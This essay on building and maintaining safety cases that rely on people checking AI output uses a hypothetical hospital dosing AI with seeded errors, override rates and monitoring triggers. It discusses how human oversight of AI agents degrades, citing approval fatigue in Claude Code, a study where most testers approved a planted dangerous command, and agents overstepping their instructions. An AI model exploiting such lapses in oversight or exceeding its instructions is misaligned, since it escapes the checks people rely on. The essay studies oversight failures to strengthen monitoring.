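However, a dose limit stops the errors that are easiest to see. It blocks a tenfold overdose, which most pharmacists would question anyway, but allows a standard dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

Suppose that in every 10,000 doses the AI makes 50 dangerous errors, of which 45 are obvious and five look plausible. Pharmacists catch all the obvious errors and miss one of the plausible ones. When the hospital installs the limits, the software stops the 45 obvious errors and the pharmacists still miss one of the other five. Their miss rate rises from 2% to 20%, although they are checking exactly as before. The limits have made the argument easier to support, but patients are no safer because one dangerous dose in 10,000 still gets through.

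The hospital therefore has to take all 14 seeded errors from those that pass the limits. A random sample of 14 from all the AI's errors would include only one or two of these, so a perfect score would be little evidence about the errors that matter. The hospital has 30 such errors in its records, which is enough for the smallest possible test, but it may need to collect more to represent all the ways a plausible dose can be wrong.

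Some AIs make few errors that a simple rule can catch. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a rule that compared the colour and shape of pills could have caught only about 7% of the AI's mistakes.

Some patients also need unusually high doses, so the hospital will want a way to override the limits. If a pharmacist can dismiss the block with one click, it is only a warning, and the safety case again depends on how people respond to warnings. Requiring a senior doctor's approval is a stronger safeguard, though the hospital would have to count how often doctors approve a dangerous dose.

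### Systems with no dose to limit

A hospital can set a maximum dose because a dose is a number, but nobody can write a similar limit for everything a general chatbot might say. "Take two more tablets" may be good advice for one person and dangerous for someone who hasn't mentioned their liver disease. A list of forbidden sentences would miss most harmful answers and block many useful ones.

Deployers can often still limit what the AI can do. For example, an AI agent that handles customer complaints might be able to issue refunds only up to £50, or to draft emails but not send them. These limits hold regardless of what the AI writes or how carefully people read it.

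Many developers already limit how long an agent works unsupervised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Stopping after ten steps limits how far a mistake can spread, but somebody still has to notice it. The paper also cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A developer could have software do part of this work by running specific tests before anyone reviews the code.

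The choice of AI also affects how much reviewing people have to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

A chatbot that only gives advice has few actions to limit, but its maker can fix the wording of some answers. For example, it could reply to every question about the dose of a medicine with the exact wording of the official leaflet. The software would sometimes fail to recognise such a question, but the maker can measure how often by running thousands of questions through it. People still have to understand the leaflet and follow it, so the maker needs evidence about that too. But it can test one fixed text instead of many variations.

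For other questions, such as whether a headache is serious, the user is the last person who can stop a wrong answer from causing harm. The maker can narrow the claim to the questions and users it has tested, but it must accept the miss rate it finds there. If that rate is too high for the harm at stake, the safety case does not support offering the chatbot for that use.

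## Keeping the claim true after release

A claim about people can be true when a system launches and false a year later. People may get used to the system and check it less, or lose the skill they need to check it. Different people may start using it. The developer may change the model without changing what users see on the screen. The safety case will read the same after any of these changes, so the hospital has to check for them.

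### Approvals that become a habit

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. These requests protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

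Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. A perfect pharmacist would approve 99.5% of the hypothetical AI's doses. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is more informative, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

People also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5%, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes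 trust building steadily but cautions that users may partly be adjusting the settings to their taste. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

None of these figures gives a miss rate. To measure one, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

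The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline happened within a session, not over months, and testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because it was announcing an automated check to replace the requests. But even if real users caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss almost half of them.

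The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so keeping a person to review the commands it allowed would have stopped very few more.

### Skill that goes unused

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI to mark adenomas. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

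The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of more than 27 years.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The detection rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

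It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just made less effort. Three months is a short time to forget the habits of a career, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which might have helped settle the question. Other evidence points against deskilling. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal".

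The hospital needs to know whether its pharmacists are making less effort or losing skill, because more time per dose might restore effort but not skill. Stein recommends periodic exercises in which reviewers work without the AI, and warns that an organisation can maintain its output while losing the ability to detect errors independently. Each pharmacist could work out 20 doses a month unaided, and the hospital could compare the results with a baseline.

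The baseline for how people perform without the AI has to be recorded before launch. At the Polish colonoscopy centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, over the same months, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures would make the AI look like an improvement, even though doctors using it found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived.

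### Different people and different uses

An AI's users may come to differ from the people its developer tested. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and the fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia. Six months after signing up, users had also tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. A comprehension test on English speakers in 2023 therefore covers a shrinking share of users, though these figures don't show that newer users are less safe.

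The same thing can happen in a hospital on a much smaller scale. Suppose the 30 people who approve doses miss 1.5% of dangerous errors on average. Six leave, and their replacements miss 5%. The new average is:

0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.2%

The claim that staff miss at most 2% is now false, although no individual has become any worse at checking.

### Emotional reliance and a model that changes

Developers of general chatbots may need to claim that few users become attached to the product at the expense of their relationships or well-being. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

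OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Rare conditions are hard to count automatically because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If 15 users in 10,000 are attached, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 100 false alarms.

*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) summarises an analysis of 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum. Signs of emotional dependence began rising almost immediately after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of complaints about its successor, GPT-5. The summary contrasts this with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%, but people who complain about a new model are hardly typical users, and some may have been upset at losing the old one. Forum posts can help a developer notice that something changed, but they can't show how many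 users the change affected.

Attachment may also depend on how much people use the product. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, so this does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes. But in OpenAI's data, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, so a study of new users could miss problems that develop later.

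Meanwhile the model kept changing. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default in August 2025. An update that October, released under the same name, improved its score on OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. Results from users of the September version would therefore no longer describe the product in November. As in the FDA's lesion-detection example, the behaviour changed while the interface stayed the same. The 97% also measures only the model's replies in difficult test conversations, so finding out whether users became less attached would require data on users.

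### A monitoring plan for the pharmacy

In the hospital's simplest arrangement, one person checks each dose and may miss at most 2% of the AI's dangerous errors. The figures below are also invented. After launch, the hospital can watch three things.

The most direct check is to seed errors. Each week, the software adds one wrong dose to the work of each of the 30 people on the rota, or 390 a quarter. If they miss three or fewer, the result again supports the 2% limit with 95% confidence. If they miss eight or more, the hospital repeats its full study. Four to seven misses neither support the limit nor trigger a new study. If the true miss rate were 1%, this rule would trigger an unnecessary study in fewer than 5% of quarters. If the rate had risen to 4%, the rule would detect the increase about 99% of the time. Both figures assume that misses are independent, and the rule would be less reliable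 if they clustered.

Three misses in any one week should also prompt a new study, because a quarter is a long time to wait if checking has dropped sharply. At a true miss rate of 1%, three misses in a week would happen by chance about once every six years. If the launch study seeded an error every day, the hospital should treat the first quarter of weekly seeding as a new test, because people may be less alert when errors are rarer.

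The override rate is how often staff reject or change the AI's dose. It can stay the same even as staff catch fewer dangerous doses. For example, if 50 of every 10,000 doses are dangerous, staff might override 49 of them along with 199 correct doses. A year later, they might override 40 dangerous doses and 208 correct ones. The total is 248 both times, but ten dangerous doses now get through instead of one.

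To separate the two rates, specialists have to judge whether the AI was right. They can review every overridden dose and a random sample of approved ones. The sample will reveal a gross failure, but using it to confirm the limit of 1 in 10,000 would require reviewing about 30,000 doses and finding no dangerous ones. Measuring how often staff override the AI when it is wrong takes much less work with seeded errors.

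The third measure is time per check, which the software can record for every dose. Under Lijo's model, if an error takes half a minute to find on average, pharmacists who check for two minutes miss 1.8% of errors, and those who check for a minute and a half miss 5%. Real pharmacists may get faster because they get better, so a shorter time is a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem. The advantage of this measure is that a change shows up within days.

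| What the hospital watches | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors missed | 3 of 30 in a week, or 8 of 390 in a quarter |
| Correct doses overridden | Half or double the rate in the launch study |
| Median time per check | Below 1 minute 45 seconds, with no harmless explanation |
| Kidney-list drugs approved without opening the results | More than 1% |
| People on the rota | 3 or more who have joined since the last test |
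| Model, screen, flags or settings | Any change, before staff use it |

The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do while it waits for the new results. It might add a second checker, or have staff work out doses of kidney-list drugs before they see the AI's proposal. Without such a rule, a busy pharmacy could ignore a trigger for months.

The claim should have an expiry date even if nothing triggers a test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a case remains valid. UK nuclear operators must review their safety cases periodically as a condition of their licence.

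### The ethics of planting errors

Seeding live work means showing a dangerous dose to staff who treat patients, so the first duty is to make sure no patient can receive it. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so nothing dangerous ran when they approved it. The hospital could similarly attach each seeded dose to an invented patient, so that there is no real order. If the software instead changes a real patient's dose, it has to restore the correct one immediately, keep the false one out of the medical record and avoid delaying treatment. Invented patients are safer, but staff may learn to recognise them, which would make the test useless.

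A block on seeded doses can fail. With 1,560 seeded errors a year and a miss rate of 2%, staff would approve about 31. If the block failed once in 1,000 times, a seeded dose would get past it about once in 32 years. The hospital needs evidence for that failure rate, and it should stop seeding if the block ever fails.

Anthropic's testers were paid volunteers, but a pharmacist cannot easily decline a test at work, so the hospital should consult all staff before it starts seeding errors and tell them that it does so, though not when. It should reveal each error as soon as the person has decided, before anyone phones a ward about a fictitious patient.

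Disciplining people over the results would be unfair when each person sees only 13 seeded errors a quarter. Someone with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 23% chance of missing at least one. Discipline would also make the data less reliable, because colleagues would have a reason to warn one another about the seeded errors. The hospital can report results for the whole rota and offer private feedback, but it cannot ignore someone who repeatedly misses errors. It should explain beforehand when it would intervene.

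Seeding seems worth the staff time it takes from real patients, because it shows whether the main safeguard works. At two minutes each, 30 seeded doses a week take an hour in total. A hospital that had removed most of its dependence on the pharmacist, for example with fixed dose limits, could seed less often.

### What incident reports leave out

Reports of harm can miss many events, although waiting for them would be simpler. Reviewers at the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General identified harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged from US hospitals in October 2018. The office then asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded the events. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% of the 266 events surveyed were missing from the hospitals' incident reporting and surveillance systems. The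 survey covered many kinds of harm, so the figure may not hold for drug errors alone.

Hospitals report even fewer harm events to outside authorities than they record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of 94 recorded events to the authorities but reported only five. If the maker of a dosing AI relied on such reports, it would learn of very few of its product's errors.

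A reviewer could at least find those harms in the patient's records. An overdose that nobody notices may leave no record of the error. Anthropic's early tests of its automated check had a similar gap. They included only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping its instructions, and these came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed were left out.

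The number of reports can fall as safety declines. If 50 in every 10,000 doses are dangerous, pharmacists who report each one they catch will file 49 reports when they miss 2% of them and 40 when they miss 20%. A manager might take the fall as a sign that the AI had improved.

### A standing list of human actions

Somebody has to notice when a change in one department affects a claim in another. To help with this, ONR considers it good practice, though not a requirement, to keep an "Operator Schedule", a list of every human action that a plant's safety case relies on. Each entry has its own identifier and records how important the action is, which faults it protects against and what equipment it needs. It also names the document that contains the evidence and gives the date for reviewing it. The schedule may also include where the action takes place, who is responsible, and which instructions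 and refresher training cover it. Anyone planning a change can then look up the actions it affects.

Part of the hospital's schedule might look like this:

| Action | Who | Depends on | Evidence | Check again if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Reject a dangerous dose | Pharmacists, on-call doctors | AI version 3, approval screen, laboratory feed | Launch study, weekly seeded errors | The model, screen, feed, rota or workload changes |
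| H2: Open the kidney results for listed drugs | Pharmacists, on-call doctors | Drug list, laboratory feed | Software log | The list or feed changes |
| H3: Know that a missing flag does not mean a safe dose | Everyone on the rota | Wording of the flag, training | Comprehension test | The flag, training or rota changes |
| H4: Keep the drug list up to date | One senior pharmacist | Notices about new drugs | Yearly audit | The job changes hands |

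Suppose the laboratory replaces its computer system. Its staff may not think of this as a change to the AI, but anyone who searches the schedule for "laboratory feed" will find H1 and H2. Before switching over, the hospital then checks that results still arrive on time and appear on the approval screen.

Changing a default setting can remove a human action altogether. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default in new Claude Code sessions for subscribers on individual and team plans who had not chosen another setting. This was probably safer for many of them than approving requests by habit, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But a company whose safety case included "a developer approves every command" could have lost that safeguard without deciding to. If its schedule had included both the approval and the setting it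 depends on, the company would have had a reason to check.

ONR's separate guidance on human factors calls for new work when a change introduces new tasks or fundamentally alters existing ones. That rule would not apply to a new version of the dosing AI, because the pharmacist would still check doses on the same screen. The schedule therefore has to list the AI's version and the kinds of error it makes, so that an update prompts a new check of H1 even when the task has not changed.
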